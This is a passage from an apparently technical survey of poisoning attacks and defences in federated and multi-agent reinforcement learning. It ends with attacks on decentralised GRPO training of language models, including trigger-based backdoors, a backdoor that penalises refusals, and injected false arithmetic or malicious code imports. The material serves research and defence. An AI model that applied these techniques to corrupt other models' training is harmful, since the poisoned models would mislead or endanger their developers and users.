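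A budget of 1, spread evenly over a 300-step episode, changes each reward by only about 0.06. It is surprising that such a small change does visible damage after the poisoned update is averaged with those of two or three honest participants, and the result needs independent replication.

Two further tests used vanilla policy gradient. With κ = 100, one attacker could poison a group of 100, but that budget is enough to change every reward in a 300-step episode by nearly 6. With κ = 1 on CartPole, the attack kept working in groups of up to 100 as long as the malicious share stayed the same. One hacked device is therefore a much smaller threat in a large fleet than in a group of four, unless it can falsify its rewards heavily.

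### Testing policies before merging them

Ma and colleagues also tested a defence in which the server runs each submitted policy for ten episodes, then weights its actor and critic by its share of the total test reward. They used vanilla policy gradient with two participants, one of them malicious. The journal version reports that the defence worked on CartPole, Hopper and Walker2d but failed on HalfCheetah. The earlier version reports only that it often helped, with a significant gap to clean training remaining.

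The weights differ too little to exclude an attacker. If the honest policy scores 100 and the poisoned one 60, the attacker still gets 37.5% of the weight.

Negative rewards cause a worse problem because they can move the merged policy away from the honest one. If the honest policy scores 20 and the poisoned one −30, the total is −10, which gives the honest participant a weight of −2 and the attacker a weight of 3. HalfCheetah policies can score below zero early in training, so this may explain the failure there.

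The defence also needs a server that can run policies in the environment. Ma and colleagues criticise earlier defences for requiring this, because it could compromise the participants' privacy.

### Filtering gradients

The best-known of those earlier defences is Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Resilience (FedPG-BR), which Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*. It tolerates malicious participants that send any vector, as long as they make up less than half of the group. The definition of a Byzantine agent therefore includes participants that carry out carefully designed attacks or train on false rewards, although Ma and colleagues call Byzantine failures naive and weak compared with a carefully designed attack.

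In each round, every participant collects a batch of episodes with the same policy and sends the server one gradient. The filter relies on σ, the maximum distance between the gradient from any single episode and the true gradient. The gradients from two honest participants can therefore differ by at most 2σ.

1. The server finds every gradient that lies within 2σ of more than half of the submissions.
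2. Among these, it picks the one closest to their mean as a reference.
3. It discards every gradient more than 2σ from the reference and averages the rest.

Averaging over a batch brings the gradients from honest participants closer together, so the server first tries a tighter threshold. With ten participants and 1,000 episodes each, the theorem allows a threshold of about 0.33σ instead of 2σ. The server returns to 2σ only if the tighter threshold leaves too few participants.

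Fan and colleagues state that the filter never discards an honest gradient and that any malicious gradient it keeps is within 3σ of the true one. The procedure as printed doesn't quite guarantee this. For example, let σ = 1 and the true gradient be 0. Six honest participants send −1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and four malicious ones send 1.5, 3, 3 and 3. All ten pass the first step, and the malicious 1.5 becomes the reference because it is closest to their mean of 1.45. The server then discards the honest −1 and keeps all four malicious gradients. The damage is still limited, because the reference can't be far from the honest group.

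After filtering, the server collects episodes of its own and uses them to make several more updates with less noise. This reduces the number of episodes each participant has to supply. If K is the number of participants and m is the malicious share, the number needed to bring the expected squared gradient down to a target g is of order

(1/K^(2/3) + m^(4/3)) / g^(5/3)

The table shows this cost relative to learning alone, leaving out constants.

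| Malicious share | 10 participants | 100 participants | 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

With no attackers, a larger group always reduces the cost. If 30% of participants are malicious, expanding the group from 100 to 1,000 hardly helps, because the second term doesn't depend on K.

Malicious participants have a larger effect than the table suggests, because the table omits constants. The theorem's error bound has one term for ordinary sampling noise and another for malicious participants. With ten participants, three of them malicious, and 100 episodes each, the malicious-participant term is about 250 times the noise term. Larger batches reduce it, but more rounds don't.

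The experiments were more encouraging. Three of ten participants sent random vectors, acted at random, or reversed their gradients and multiplied them by 2.5. On HalfCheetah, unfiltered methods did worse under these attacks than a single participant learning alone, and random actions stopped them from learning at all. FedPG-BR did about as well under attack as with ten honest participants. A fourth attack used knowledge of the filter to shift each malicious gradient by an estimated 3σ. It did only slight damage, but the shift was not designed to oppose the true gradient.

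FedPG-BR does not cover PPO. Its participants use REINFORCE or GPOMDP, simple policy-gradient methods that weight actions by observed rewards and need no critic. Fan and colleagues say their analysis covers only variance-reduced policy gradients. A PPO participant takes many clipped steps on the same batch, so σ doesn't limit how far apart two honest PPO submissions can be.

*Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Grötschla et al., 2024) presents a method that removes the central server. It also presents a version that keeps the server but doesn't need a fixed limit, such as σ, on the gradient noise. Both methods are for policy gradients, not PPO.

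### Turning the update instead of stretching it

A distance-based filter is weakest when the true gradient is small. Suppose the true gradient has length 1, σ is also 1, and three of ten participants send gradients that point the opposite way, 3σ from the true one. If all three pass the filter, the average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1, so the update makes 90% less progress. As the policy approaches a stationary point, the true gradient shrinks but the noise may not, so the same attack could reverse the update. The tighter threshold for large batches reduces this risk.

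*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) introduces the Normalized attack, which targets the direction of the merged update. Earlier attacks tried to move the update as far as possible, which can be harmless if its direction stays the same. For example, changing a clean update of (1, 0) to (3, 0) moves it a distance of 2 but keeps its direction, while changing it to (0, 1) moves it only 1.41 but turns it by 90 degrees. The Normalized attack maximises this angle, then adjusts the length of the malicious updates. In the paper's tests, it was the only attack that worked against FedPG-BR. Aggregation rules borrowed from ordinary federated learning, such as the trimmed mean, were also vulnerable to older attacks.

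The strongest attacker knows every participant's update and the server's merging rule, while a weaker one knows only the rule and the updates of the participants it controls. Fang and colleagues leave out attackers who manipulate rewards or environments, an approach they consider often impractical. Ma and colleagues argue that anyone could buy a device and feed its sensors false signals. Both can be right, since someone who controls a participant's software can send whatever update they choose, but someone who controls only its sensors can't. We therefore can't infer from FedPG-BR's success against invented gradients how well it would handle the two-critic attack.

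As a defence, Fang and colleagues divide the participants into fixed groups, and each group trains its own policy. To choose an action, the system takes a vote across the policies. If actions are continuous, it instead takes the geometric median of the proposed actions, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them.

Suppose 100 participants form ten groups, and without an attack eight groups' policies would choose left and two would choose right. Two malicious participants can corrupt at most two groups, so left still wins by at least 6 to 4. Three could tie the vote. For continuous actions, the attack can shift the chosen action by only a limited amount if malicious participants number fewer than half the groups. Here that means at most four out of 100, whereas FedPG-BR's theorem allows 49. Using more groups would protect against more attackers, but each policy would learn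 from fewer participants.

Fang and colleagues report that the voting system with robust merging rules earned about as much reward under attack as plain averaging did without an attack. They use REINFORCE as their example of a local update. The vote's guarantee should also hold for PPO, because it holds whatever a corrupted group's policy does and requires only that the other groups train separately. The guarantee is relative to the same system before an attack, so it doesn't ensure that the policy is good.

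### When honest participants face different environments

FedPG-BR assumes that honest participants face the same task, so it treats a gradient far from the majority as suspicious. Fan and colleagues name this as a limitation, since real participants often differ.

Suppose nine hospitals treat mostly adults and one treats children. If σ = 1 and the children's hospital honestly sends a gradient at a distance of 5 from the others, FedPG-BR discards it every round, and the global policy never learns from its patients. FedPG-BR would keep the gradient if the threshold were raised from 2 to 5. But by the same reasoning, malicious gradients could then be up to 7.5 from the true one instead of 3, and three attackers in ten could shift the average by 2.25 instead of 0.9.

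Testing each policy on the server has a similar weakness. If the server's simulator contains only adult patients, a policy that works well for children may score badly and get little weight.

In *MMPG*, Cao and Lai assume that participants have different goals. Their server takes the geometric median of the submitted gradients, and they prove convergence to a stationary point when fewer than half of the participants are malicious. They tested five agents, each with its own landmark to reach. Two of the agents were malicious and sent either reversed or random gradients. The median method did better than ordinary GPOMDP, which failed. These results cover policy gradients without a critic, not PPO.

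Taking the median of participants' gradients can move a parameter in the wrong direction even if everyone is honest. Suppose five participants send gradients of 1, 1, 1, −4 and −4 for one parameter. The total is −5, so lowering the parameter would help the team overall, but the median is 1, so the server raises it. Cao and Lai's proof avoids this problem by assuming that each honest gradient, multiplied by the number of participants, is close to the team's total. If participants have different goals, that assumption may be false however much data each one collects. Cao and Lai's test may have worked because the landmark tasks were similar enough.

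Hairi and colleagues' impossibility argument applies here too. A merging rule that uses only the updates cannot distinguish an honest children's hospital from an attacker imitating one, so the server needs outside information, such as proof that the hospital treats children.

Voting between groups may handle such differences better. If each group uses a plain average, the children's hospital still influences its own group's policy, and an attacker in another group can't prevent that. But the other nine policies would probably outvote that group's policy on how to treat a child. Greater differences between honest groups also make the votes closer, so fewer attackers are needed to change the result.

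Each hospital can at least compare the shared policy with its own and reject the shared one if it does worse, like the agents in Bhowmick and colleagues' separate environments. It can do this whether the shared policy is worse because of an attack or because an honest majority of hospitals has different patients.

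## How corrupting one agent changes what the others learn

The takeover attack requires shared critics, and attacks on federated training require a server that merges updates. Even if agents share only an environment, an attacker can change what they all learn by changing how one of them behaves.

### A two-player example

Two players each choose a number, x₁ and x₂. Player i receives a utility (game theory's word for reward) of

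−x_i² + x_i·x_j + a·x_i

where x_j is the other player's number and a is a constant. Player i's best response is (x_j + a)/2. If a = 1 for both players, play settles at (1, 1). This is the game's Nash equilibrium, the point where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose an attacker alters player 1's feedback so that it learns as if its value of a were 2. Player 1 moves to 1.5, which raises player 2's best response to 1.25. Player 1 then moves to 1.625, and the two keep adjusting until they settle at (5/3, 4/3). Player 2 has moved half as far as player 1, even though the attacker did not alter player 2's feedback, so a filter on player 2's data would have nothing to remove.

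This attack helps both players, raising player 1's true utility from 1 to 1.11 and player 2's from 1 to 1.78. If the attacker makes player 1 learn as if a were 0 instead, play settles at (1/3, 2/3) and both players' utilities fall to 0.44. An attacker who wants to do harm therefore has to know in which direction to change a.

### An attack that gets cheaper over time

The simplest way to make player 1 behave as if a were 2 is to add x₁ to every utility it observes. At the new equilibrium, this means adding 5/3 in every round, so the total cost grows in proportion to time. Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, found a cheaper method. In this example, their attacker would change player 1's observed utility by

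x₁ − (x₂/2 + 1)

The first term gives player 1 the same false incentive as before. The second depends only on player 2's choice, so it doesn't affect which choice looks best to player 1. The total change is −0.5 at (1, 1) and zero at (5/3, 4/3), so the attacker needs to falsify less as play approaches the new equilibrium.

Player 1 still faces the false incentive if it experiments. With player 2 at 4/3, player 1's true best response is 7/6, which would earn it 1.36. The attacker would report 0.86 instead, less than the 1.11 that player 1 gets by staying at 5/3. As with the adversarial MDP, the attacker makes most of its changes to the rewards when the learner deviates.

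In general, the attacker picks one victim and a shift b, then replaces the victim's utility u with

u(x + b) + u(BR − b) − u(BR)

Here x is the victim's action and BR is its true best response to the other players, whose actions are the same in all three terms. The first term moves the victim's apparent best response from BR to BR − b. The other two make the false utility equal the true one at BR − b. The example uses b = −0.5.

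Yao and colleagues prove that this works in strongly monotone games. Roughly, these are games where each player's utility curves downwards in its own action strongly enough to outweigh the players' effects on one another. Such games have a single Nash equilibrium, and several algorithms are known to reach it even when each player sees only the utility it received (bandit feedback). The example above is strongly monotone, and so is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

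The attack makes the players converge to a different point whenever they use an algorithm that converges at a polynomial rate in such games, and the total corruption grows more slowly than time. The shift b must be small enough to keep the altered game strongly monotone, although any size works in Cournot competition. The theorem also gives a lower bound on the distance between the old and new equilibria. In the two-player example, the bound is 0.17 and the actual distance is 0.75. In Cournot competition with n firms, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

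The attacker must know the victim's utility function and see everyone's actions before it alters the feedback. It doesn't need to know the other players' utilities.

### Faster learners are easier to steer

A learner that converges quickly also reaches the attacker's equilibrium quickly, after which the attacker has little left to falsify. Yao and colleagues prove that if the players' typical distance from equilibrium after t rounds shrinks like t^(−q), the total amount of falsification over T rounds is at most of order T^(1−2q/3).

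Conversely, they prove that MD-SCB, the fastest known algorithm for this setting, still reaches the true equilibrium if the total corruption stays below order T^(1−q), where q is the convergence rate set by its learning rate. The table shows both limits for a million rounds, without constants, so only comparisons between rows mean much.

| Convergence rate q | Corruption that MD-SCB withstands | Corruption that is enough for the attack |
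|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (fastest possible) | 32,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.15 | 126,000 | 251,000 |
| 0.05 | 501,000 | 631,000 |

Yao and colleagues leave the gap between the two limits as an open problem. The attack probably requires less total change in utility than their bound suggests. The change in each round is at most proportional to the players' distance from the new equilibrium, and the average distance shrinks like t^(−q). Adding this up over T rounds gives a total of order T^(1−q), which would match the limit for MD-SCB.

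A designer can therefore make the players harder to steer by slowing their learning, but the slowdown can be large. If the total corruption grows like T^0.7, MD-SCB's squared error shrinks like T^(−0.2) with the best setting. Cutting that error to a tenth takes 100,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times as many at the fastest rate without an attacker. The designer also has to know roughly how much corruption to expect.

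Yao and colleagues tested the attack on Cournot games with 10, 50 and 100 firms, all running MD-SCB, and averaged the results over 20 simulations. Poisoning a single firm kept the group from reaching the true equilibrium. The attack needed the least corruption when the firms learned fastest, as the theory predicts, and it shifted larger groups less.

The test doesn't quite match the theorem, however, because a firm can't produce less than 0. In the ten-firm game, each firm should produce about 16.4 units, and with the paper's shift of 10, the formula puts the victim's new output at −1.8. If the attack works as described, the victim would stop producing and the others would each rise to 18. The victim could never reach the point where its false and true utilities agree, so the attacker would have to keep changing the victim's utility by about 1 in every round, and the total change would eventually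 grow in proportion to time. The floor at 0 may also explain why larger groups moved less. With 100 firms, each produces only 1.8 units before the attack, so the victim has little to cut.

These results come from games with no states, where each player adjusts a single action directly instead of training a policy network and a critic. PPO agents also respond to one another's behaviour, so poisoning one of them could well shift the others, but the cost bounds and the trade-off with speed don't carry over to PPO.

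### Exploiting another player's experiments

A player may be able to shift the equilibrium without falsifying any feedback. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) shows how it can do this if it gets some advance information about another player's experiments.

A player who sees only its own utility has to learn by trial and error. It adds a small random nudge to its action and then moves in the direction of the nudges that did well. Other players are also experimenting, but the effects of their nudges average out if they are independent of its own. If player 2 finds out player 1's nudge in time to move half as far in the same direction, player 1 will attribute the effect of both movements to its own nudge.

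In the two-player example at (1, 1), player 1 has no reason to move, because nudging its number by 0.1 in either direction lowers its utility to 0.99. If player 2 copies half of each nudge, player 1 gets 1.045 when it goes up and 0.945 when it goes down, so it learns that a higher number is better. Apart from the small nudges, play settles at (1.5, 1.25), where player 2's utility is 1.56 instead of 1.

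The information can be noisy or sometimes missing, since the size of the shift depends on the information's average correlation with the nudges. Tang and colleagues simulated two players who divide their demand between two resources. The deceptive player received a noisy signal in 75% of rounds, and its long-run cost fell by about 1.15. They also prove that play converges close to the shifted equilibrium as long as the copying is weak enough to preserve strong monotonicity.

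Three countermeasures brought play back near the true equilibrium: delaying the leaked signal by one round, having the victim randomly reverse its nudge after the leak, and having it draw a new nudge after the leak. All three remove the correlation between the signal and the nudge the victim uses. The last two wouldn't help if the leak revealed the action the victim finally takes.

PPO also explores by choosing actions at random, so a similar attack might be possible if an agent's random numbers leaked. Tang and colleagues analyse a simpler algorithm, and their result doesn't establish that such an attack would work on PPO.

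### Poisoning through a peer's behaviour

*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who wants to teach the victim a particular target policy. The attacker controls the victim's peer, another agent, during training, but does not tamper with the victim's observations, rewards or learning algorithm. Gleave and colleagues had earlier used a hostile agent to defeat a victim that had already finished training.

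The peer normally follows a default policy. To avoid attention, the attacker changes this policy as little as possible. Formally, it solves this problem:

- choose a policy for the peer
- so as to minimise its distance from the default policy
- where every deterministic victim policy whose return is within a margin m of the best agrees with the target policy in all the states that the target visits.

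The distance is based on how much the probability of each of the peer's actions changes in each state. The last condition makes the attack work even if the victim learns only an approximately optimal policy.

Mohammadi and colleagues give a one-step example. The peer chooses a or b, and the victim chooses a, b or nothing. The victim gets 1 for matching the peer, 0 for a mismatch and a fixed reward for choosing nothing. By default the peer always chooses a, so the victim should too.

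Suppose doing nothing gives the victim a reward of 0.7, and the attacker wants that to be the victim's best choice by a margin of 0.1. The attacker can make the peer choose a 60% of the time and b 40% of the time. Matching a then gives the victim an average reward of 0.6 and matching b gives 0.4, so it learns to do nothing. When the peer goes back to always choosing a, the victim gets 0.7 instead of the 1 it would get by matching a, at least until it learns again.

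If choosing nothing gives a reward of only 0.4, the attack is impossible. The peer must choose one of its two actions, a or b, at least half the time, so the victim can always get an average reward of 0.5 or more by matching that action. An attacker who could change rewards directly could still succeed by raising the reward for choosing nothing above 1. Controlling a peer is therefore a weaker form of attack than changing rewards, although it is more realistic.

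In larger tasks, it is hard even to tell whether an attack exists. If every state can be reached, checking a proposed peer policy is fairly easy, because the target policy only has to beat, by the margin m, each policy that differs from it in one state. Finding a peer policy that passes is harder, since the peer affects both the victim's rewards and which states the victim visits. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. They also give a sufficient condition for the attack to be possible, and upper and lower bounds on its cost.

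They propose two ways to find an attack. If the attacker has a model of a small task, it can search by making cautious changes to the peer's policy, while reducing the amount by which the policy violates the constraints. For neural networks, they relax the problem and train the peer to minimise

imitation loss − λ × (target policy's return − best alternative's return)

The imitation loss measures how far the peer departs from its default behaviour, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to success. A second network simulates the victim and searches for the best alternative to the target. This version no longer guarantees that the victim adopts the target.

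Mohammadi and colleagues tested both methods on single-agent tasks adapted for two agents and on modified multi-agent benchmarks. They report that the methods found effective attacks that changed the peer's default policy only slightly. The approach assumes that the victim comes close to its best response to the peer. A PPO agent might get stuck on a worse policy, in which case the attack could fail without the agent being any better off.

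A backdoor in one agent can also harm the rest of a cooperative team, as Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) show in *BLAST* with tests that include multi-agent PPO. The harm comes from what the backdoored agent does once triggered, so the results don't show that its teammates learn anything wrong.

### Why an attacker may need to change both rewards and actions

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) considers a more powerful attacker that sits between all the agents and their environment. It can replace any agent's action before the environment responds and change any reward before the agent sees it. The attacker wants all the agents to follow a target policy. An attack is efficient and successful if both its total cost and the number of times agents depart from the target policy grow more slowly than the number of steps.

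Steering several agents is harder than steering one, because what is best for each agent depends on what the others do. The attacker has to make the target behaviour an equilibrium and also rule out every other equilibrium, including approximate ones that a learning algorithm might accept. Otherwise the agents might settle on one of those instead.

Liu and Lai prove that in some games no attack that changes only rewards, or only actions, can be both efficient and successful, even if the attacker knows everything about the game. This result covers attacks that don't depend on the history of play. Two small examples illustrate how such attacks can fall short.

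An attacker who can change only an agent's actions may be unable to make it prefer a target action. In a one-step task, for example, the target action gives a reward of 0.2 and the other two actions give 0.5 and 0.9. The attacker can replace either of the other actions with a worse one, but the agent still gets at least 0.2, so it has no reason to prefer the target.

Suppose an attacker can change only rewards, and false rewards, like true ones, must lie between 0 and 1. In state X, the target action gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to a state with no further reward. Another action leads to state Y, where the agent receives 1. Cutting the immediate reward for that action to 0 doesn't help, because the agent still receives 1 in Y. If the target policy often reaches Y from elsewhere, the attacker would have to keep falsifying rewards in either X or Y, and the total falsification would grow in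 proportion to time.

A mixed attack can solve both problems by replacing the forbidden action with the target action and reporting a reward of 0. In the first example, the agent then gets 0 instead of 0.2. In the second, it gets 0 and misses out on Y, which is worse than the 0.1 it would have earned by obeying. The attacker intervenes only when an agent disobeys, and it needs to know the target policy but not the rewards or the rules of the environment. The attack works only if the target policy gives each agent a reward above 0.

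Replacing the actions also makes each agent's rewards look as if all its teammates were already following the target, so one agent's exploration doesn't distort what the others learn.

Liu and Lai prove that their mixed attack is efficient and successful against any agents whose regret grows more slowly than time. They also consider a harder case, in which the attacker knows only its own reward function and must find a suitable target policy during the attack. For this case they analyse an approximate attack on V-learning, an algorithm in which each agent learns separately. The theory covers games with finitely many states and actions, and PPO has no general guarantee of low regret.

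### Poisoning a fixed dataset for several agents

Some agents learn from recorded data without acting in the environment. *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies an attacker who changes the rewards in such a dataset before the agents see it. The attacker tries to make the smallest change that turns a target joint policy into a dominant strategy, meaning that in every state, each agent's target action is best for it whatever the other agents do.

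For example, two agents each choose A or B. The table shows one agent's reward; the other's is the mirror image.

| This agent's choice | Other agent chooses A | Other agent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 |

Both agents choosing B is already a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that switched to A alone would see its reward drop from 1 to 0. Both choosing A is also an equilibrium, and a better one for the agents. An attacker who wants them to choose B can lower the reward for both choosing A from 3 to 1.5 in both agents' data. B is then better by at least 0.5 whatever the other agent does, so a rational agent will choose it without having to predict its teammate.

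*Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that this can require much smaller changes to the rewards than attacking each agent separately, and that it works on several types of learner. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, by Wu, McMahan and colleagues, considers a less demanding goal for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The attacker only has to make the target policy the unique Nash equilibrium of every game that is plausible given the data.

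### Learning which teammates to trust

Checking its own rewards won't protect an agent from a hostile peer, because those rewards haven't been tampered with. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes that agents learn to judge from experience which teammates are Byzantine.

At the start of each episode, every agent is secretly assigned a type, cooperative or adversarial, with at most one adversarial agent. If there is one, an adversary controls its actions for the whole episode. The other agents see only their own observations and don't know which agent, if any, is adversarial. Each of them keeps a belief, a probability for each possible assignment of types given what it has seen so far, and its policy takes this belief as an input.

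Earlier methods effectively prepared for the average case. Suppose relying on a teammate earns an agent 10 if the teammate is cooperative and 0 if it is hostile, while working alone always earns 6. If half of all teammates are hostile, relying on them earns 5 on average, so an agent that can't tell them apart always works alone. An agent that can learn a teammate's type should rely on that teammate whenever the probability of hostility is below 40%. Once its beliefs are accurate, it earns 10 with cooperative teammates and 6 with hostile ones, an average of 8.

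Li and colleagues aim for what they call an ex interim robust Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium. At each point, the agents choose the policies with the highest expected value under their current beliefs, assuming that an adversary of each type does as much harm as it can. The older, ex ante solution uses the initial probabilities throughout. Li and colleagues prove that both equilibria exist when there are finitely many agents, states, observations and actions, although the agents may have to randomise. As an episode goes on, the ex interim policy ends up doing at least as well as the ex ante one against a worst-case adversary, provided that agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and every type has a nonzero initial probability.

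A two-timescale actor-critic method trains the agents and a simulated adversary together to find the equilibrium. The adversary's policy learns faster than the agents' policies, so the agents always face something close to the worst attack on their current behaviour. The consensus methods described earlier also use two timescales, but there the critics learn faster than the actors.

The method converges to the equilibrium with probability 1 under several conditions. The learning rates must meet the same requirements as in the consensus proof, with the adversary in place of the critics and each side's rate weighted by how often it learns. The action values must also change smoothly, and other technical assumptions must hold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that convergence in a limited number of samples, without restrictive assumptions, remains an open problem.

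An agent can't apply Bayes' rule exactly because it doesn't know its teammates' policies, so a neural network estimates the belief instead. The network learns from the true types, which are known during training because the developer assigns them.

Li and colleagues built the method on multi-agent PPO and tested it on a small matrix game and two harder tasks. In Level-based Foraging, four agents collect three items of food on a 12 by 12 grid. In StarCraft II, four units fight three opponents, which becomes an even fight if one of the four turns hostile. After training, the researchers fixed the agents' policies and trained a new adversary to take over each agent in turn. With five random seeds, this gave 20 attacks for each four-agent task.

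Under attack, the belief-based agents came close to the maximum reward in both tasks (1.0 in foraging and 20 in StarCraft). They did about as well as agents that were told the true types, and without an attacker they did about as well as ordinary multi-agent PPO. Li and colleagues also tested teammates that acted at random, noisy observations, and adversaries trained against other methods. Averaged over all the attacks, their agents beat the baselines by 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft.

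In the recorded battles, beliefs seemed to help agents avoid being misled by a hostile unit. When one unit moved away from the fight, agents trained with an older method followed it and left a single teammate facing three opponents. Agents trained with the ex ante version sometimes mistook the hostile unit's advance for help and retreated, which exposed a weaker teammate. The belief-based agents kept concentrating their fire and protecting damaged units.

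This defence protects trained policies but not the training process, where the developer simulates the only adversary and labels it correctly. A real attacker who controlled a peer during training could corrupt what both the policies and the belief network learn, especially if the peer stayed close to its default behaviour, as in the attack by Mohammadi and colleagues. The tests also involved only one hostile agent at a time.

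In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) likewise hardens multi-agent PPO against attacks made after training, in this case altered observations. The agents' success rate under the worst attack rose from 2.5% to 59.2%, but Ahmed did not test the method against poisoned training data.

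## Poisoned answers in decentralised training of language models

In decentralised training, language models on several computers can learn from one another by generating answers to questions and training on the whole pool of answers. A malicious participant can spread unwanted behaviour through its answers alone, without sending false parameters or gradients.

### The earlier route through human preferences

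When developers train a language model with PPO, they often first ask people to compare pairs of answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people prefer, and PPO trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An attacker can therefore corrupt the reward by submitting false comparisons. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes comparisons that teach the reward model to prefer harmful answers when a trigger appears in the request. PPO then works as designed but optimises a false reward, as a learner does in an adversarial MDP.

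The attacker may need to write only a few comparisons. If 50 out of 10,000 contain the trigger and the attacker wrote all 50, only 0.5% of the data is false, but the reward model is trained on no honest comparisons that contain the trigger.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) usually avoids this route because a program calculates the reward, for example by checking the final answer to a maths problem. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* calls GRPO essentially robust to preference poisoning for this reason. GRPO can still be vulnerable to other false data. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned training data can plant a backdoor even with checkable rewards. The poisoned data reward the model for harmful responses when a trigger is present and penalise refusals.

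### How GRPO scores an answer

Instead of using a critic, GRPO calculates each answer's advantage from the rewards of a group of answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes 12 answers, and each earns 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If three are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

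| Correct answers out of 12 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.32 | −0.30 |
| 3 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 9 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 12 | 0 | – |

GRPO applies this one number to every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, so if a correct solution contains an irrelevant sentence, training makes that sentence more likely along with the rest of the solution.

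Training may even reinforce the irrelevant sentence more strongly than the solution. The gradient on a token's score is proportional to the advantage times (1 − p), where p is the probability the model already gave that token. With an advantage of 1.73, this product is about 0.09 for a token with a probability of 95% and about 1.73 for one with a probability of 0.1%. A model training alone rarely generates such unlikely text, so training rarely reinforces it, but an outsider can supply any amount of it.

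### Training on other nodes' answers

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, present what they believe are the first attacks on decentralised GRPO. Two of the three authors work at Gensyn, a company that builds decentralised training systems, so they have a commercial interest in showing that defences work. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Each participating computer, or node, writes answers with its own model.
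2. The nodes send one another all the answers as text.
3. Each node scores the answers with the reward program, calculates the advantages and updates its own model.

Nobody merges parameters or gradients, so the robust merging rules from federated training have nothing to filter.

The nodes can divide the work in two ways, which Blagoev and colleagues call horizontal and vertical. Suppose four nodes need 12 answers to each of 32 questions. In the horizontal arrangement, the nodes share the same prompts, and each node writes three answers to every question. In the vertical arrangement, each node chooses its own eight questions and writes all 12 answers to each.

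The attacker has the same reward program as everyone else, along with correct worked solutions. It adds unwanted content to a solution without changing the final answer, so the reward stays at 1. In two further tests, the attacker had no solutions, so it generated several answers to each question and took the most common result as correct. The attacks worked as well as before.

PPO's probability ratio does not protect honest nodes from poisoned answers in these experiments. The honest nodes treat the answers as their own and calculate both probabilities in the ratio with their own model, so the ratio starts at 1. Each batch also gets only one update, so PPO's clip never takes effect. If the ratio instead divided the honest model's probability by the attacker's, it would be close to 0 for a fixed phrase that the attacker always inserts and an honest model would almost never write. The phrase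 would then hardly affect the update, but the honest nodes couldn't rely on a probability reported by the attacker.

### What one malicious node taught the others

The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters, on three honest nodes and one malicious node. The models solved school maths problems, except in the code test, where they wrote Python programs to answer maths questions. The results are averages over five random seeds.

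| What the attacker taught | Prompts | Effect on the honest models |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | Shared | In almost 100% of answers within about 40 rounds |
| False arithmetic (2 and 2 make 5) | Locally chosen | About 90% success |
| Importing the attacker's code library | Shared | Over 50% success |
| Needlessly long answers | Locally chosen | Length more than doubled |

For the false arithmetic, the attacker picked questions that naturally involve adding or multiplying 2 and 2. Its solutions gave the result as 5 but continued with 4, so they still reached the right final answer. Honest models that learned the false sum sometimes carried the 5 through the calculation and got the answer wrong. Their accuracy dropped significantly on held-out questions that involve these sums. The 90% figure excludes other wrong results, such as 2 + 2 = 3, which the models also began to produce.

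The code result may understate the risk. Blagoev and colleagues counted an attack as failed if the answer imported the library but didn't use its functions. But importing a Python library normally runs code from it, so the import alone could do harm.

To teach the model to write long answers, the attacker used it to generate many answers to each question and submitted the longest correct one. These answers came entirely from the model and their reasoning was sound, so they contained nothing false for a filter to detect.

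The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters. Success rates passed 50% after 20 rounds, although most attacks took effect more slowly than on the smaller models. The code attack did no better than before, while the long-answer attack did more damage.

The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain why more capable models are harder to poison. Suppose three of the 12 answers to a shared question are poisoned but correct. If all nine honest answers are wrong, each poisoned answer gets an advantage of +1.73. This falls to +0.58 if six of the honest answers are correct, and to 0 if all nine are. The attacker therefore has the most influence early in training or on difficult questions.

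### Shared and locally chosen prompts

Blagoev and colleagues also varied the proportion of malicious nodes. With shared prompts, the inserted-phrase attack failed when this proportion was very low, but the false-arithmetic attack, which used locally chosen prompts, lost little of its effect. They conclude that training is easier to attack with few malicious nodes when prompts are chosen locally.

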